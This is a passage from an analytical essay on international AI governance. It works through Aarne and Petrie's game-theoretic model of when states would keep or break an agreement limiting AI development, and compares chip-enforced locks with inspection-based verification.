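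Governments could also reduce delay by agreeing on future changes now. Suppose they set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that falls automatically as algorithms improve. Later deadlock would not weaken the cap, because it would keep falling. But the rate is hard to choose. At the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, the cap should be 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP after a year, and at the highest 1.7×10²⁴, 20 times lower. A schedule based on the wrong estimate would either allow dangerous models or ban many safe ones, so members would still need a way to correct it.

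### Whether states would stay in

Even a well-designed agreement is of little use if its members do better by breaking it. The model in Aarne and Petrie's report, introduced earlier with the chips' locks, gives a condition for when they would. In it, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two rival states, and either a catastrophe or losing the race that follows a breach is worth 0.

Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance of catastrophe in it, and p the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first is then worth W × (1 − d) × p, and a state does better by cooperating if this is less than 1.

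Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, cooperating is worth 1, and the first state to defect has a 75% chance of winning. Without any risk of catastrophe, defecting would be worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, which is more than cooperating. With a risk d of catastrophe, it is worth 1.125 × (1 − d), which is less than 1 if d is more than one ninth, or about 11.1%. Aarne and Petrie's main text rounds this threshold to 10%, but at exactly 10% defecting is worth 1.0125, still slightly more than cooperating.

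Aarne and Petrie assume, as a compromise, that a state values winning 1.5 times as much as cooperation. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put the figure at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. They base their 10% risk of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because an uncontrolled race is more dangerous than the average future, and because they also count a major war as a catastrophe.

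The least realistic assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5, the defector gets 1.5 with a probability of 75% and 0.5 with a probability of 25%, which averages 1.25. Cooperation then pays only if the risk of catastrophe is above 20%. The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

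| Change to the example | Cooperation pays if the risk of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Losing is worth 0.5 | 20% |
| Winning is worth 2 | 33% |
| First defector wins 90% of the time | 26% |
| First defector wins 60% of the time | 0% (it always pays) |

Aarne and Petrie's report misstates one of its general rules. Cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning, not above 1/W as printed. The two thresholds are equal when W is 2. When W is 3, a 50% risk exceeds the printed threshold of 33%, yet a defector with a 75% chance of winning can expect 3 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 from cheating, which is more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. The error doesn't affect the main condition or the 11% result.

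Extending the model to more than two states shows that distribution can make defection more likely even when each state's temptation to defect stays the same. Suppose states value resources in proportion to their share, with an equal share worth 1, so that winning everything is worth 2 to each of two states and 5 to each of five. If defecting first raises a state's chance of winning by half, that chance goes from 50% to 75% with two states and from 20% to 30% with five. Defecting is therefore worth 1.5 in both cases, before allowing for catastrophe. But if each state had an independent 5% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% with two states and 23% with five.

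Joining is a harder decision for whichever state is ahead. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The weaker state can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it has good reason to offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, until the agreement is worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The leader's advantage is another reason to doubt that the United States would accept one vote among equals, but the weaker state's incentive to make concessions suggests that a bargain is possible.

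### When inspections hold better than locks

Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than rules that chips enforce, because the other side can respond to a breach at once. If this keeps the defector's chance of winning near 50%, defecting is worth at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and cooperation is the better choice even without any risk of catastrophe.

Quick detection limits how far a party that cheated could get ahead. At AI's recent pace, with time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, that party would gain roughly 5% in time horizon on a rival that could respond within a week, and roughly 78% on one whose chips stayed locked for three months.

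Verification has a different danger because members would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could all immediately use those chips for forbidden training. In the model, this greater danger discourages defection, which makes the agreement more stable but not necessarily safer. For example, if a verification agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing, and a collapse brings a 30% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is 1.5%. A binding agreement that is twice as likely to collapse, but brings only a 10% risk of catastrophe when it does, has an overall risk of 1%.

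Binding rules become the more stable choice if a state could gain an unbeatable advantage within hours of a breach, because discovering the breach would then be no help and only a lock could prevent it. Aarne and Petrie didn't find this scenario particularly plausible in April 2025. Their judgement depends on AI research not becoming fast enough to turn a few hours' head start into a permanent lead, so it should be reconsidered if the forecasts for 2027 prove right.

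Locks also work better if breaking them is slow. A team that had to open each chip by hand, at 100 a day, would need almost three years to unlock a data centre of 100,000 chips, and its rivals would have a good chance of noticing. But a flaw in the firmware might let the team unlock all of them in a day, and no government could be certain that its rivals hadn't found one.

Weaker states may have their own reason to prefer binding rules. A stronger rival can leave a verification agreement just by announcing it, but with locked chips it would have to break the locks or build new chips without them, which takes time. Aarne and Petrie think this lasting influence could reassure a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, and that might otherwise be tempted to attack before its position got worse.

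An agreement could combine the two by having chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and using verification for everything else. Developers of other powerful models would have to share safety test results that their rivals could check. A flaw in the chips' locks would affect fewer activities, and the agreement wouldn't rely on automatic decisions in difficult cases.

In the model, any breach ends the agreement, but real states could respond in smaller steps. If inspectors found one secret data centre, everyone would wonder how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the guilty state could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to win back trust. They reason that the agreement could recover unless the breach had already given that state too large a lead.
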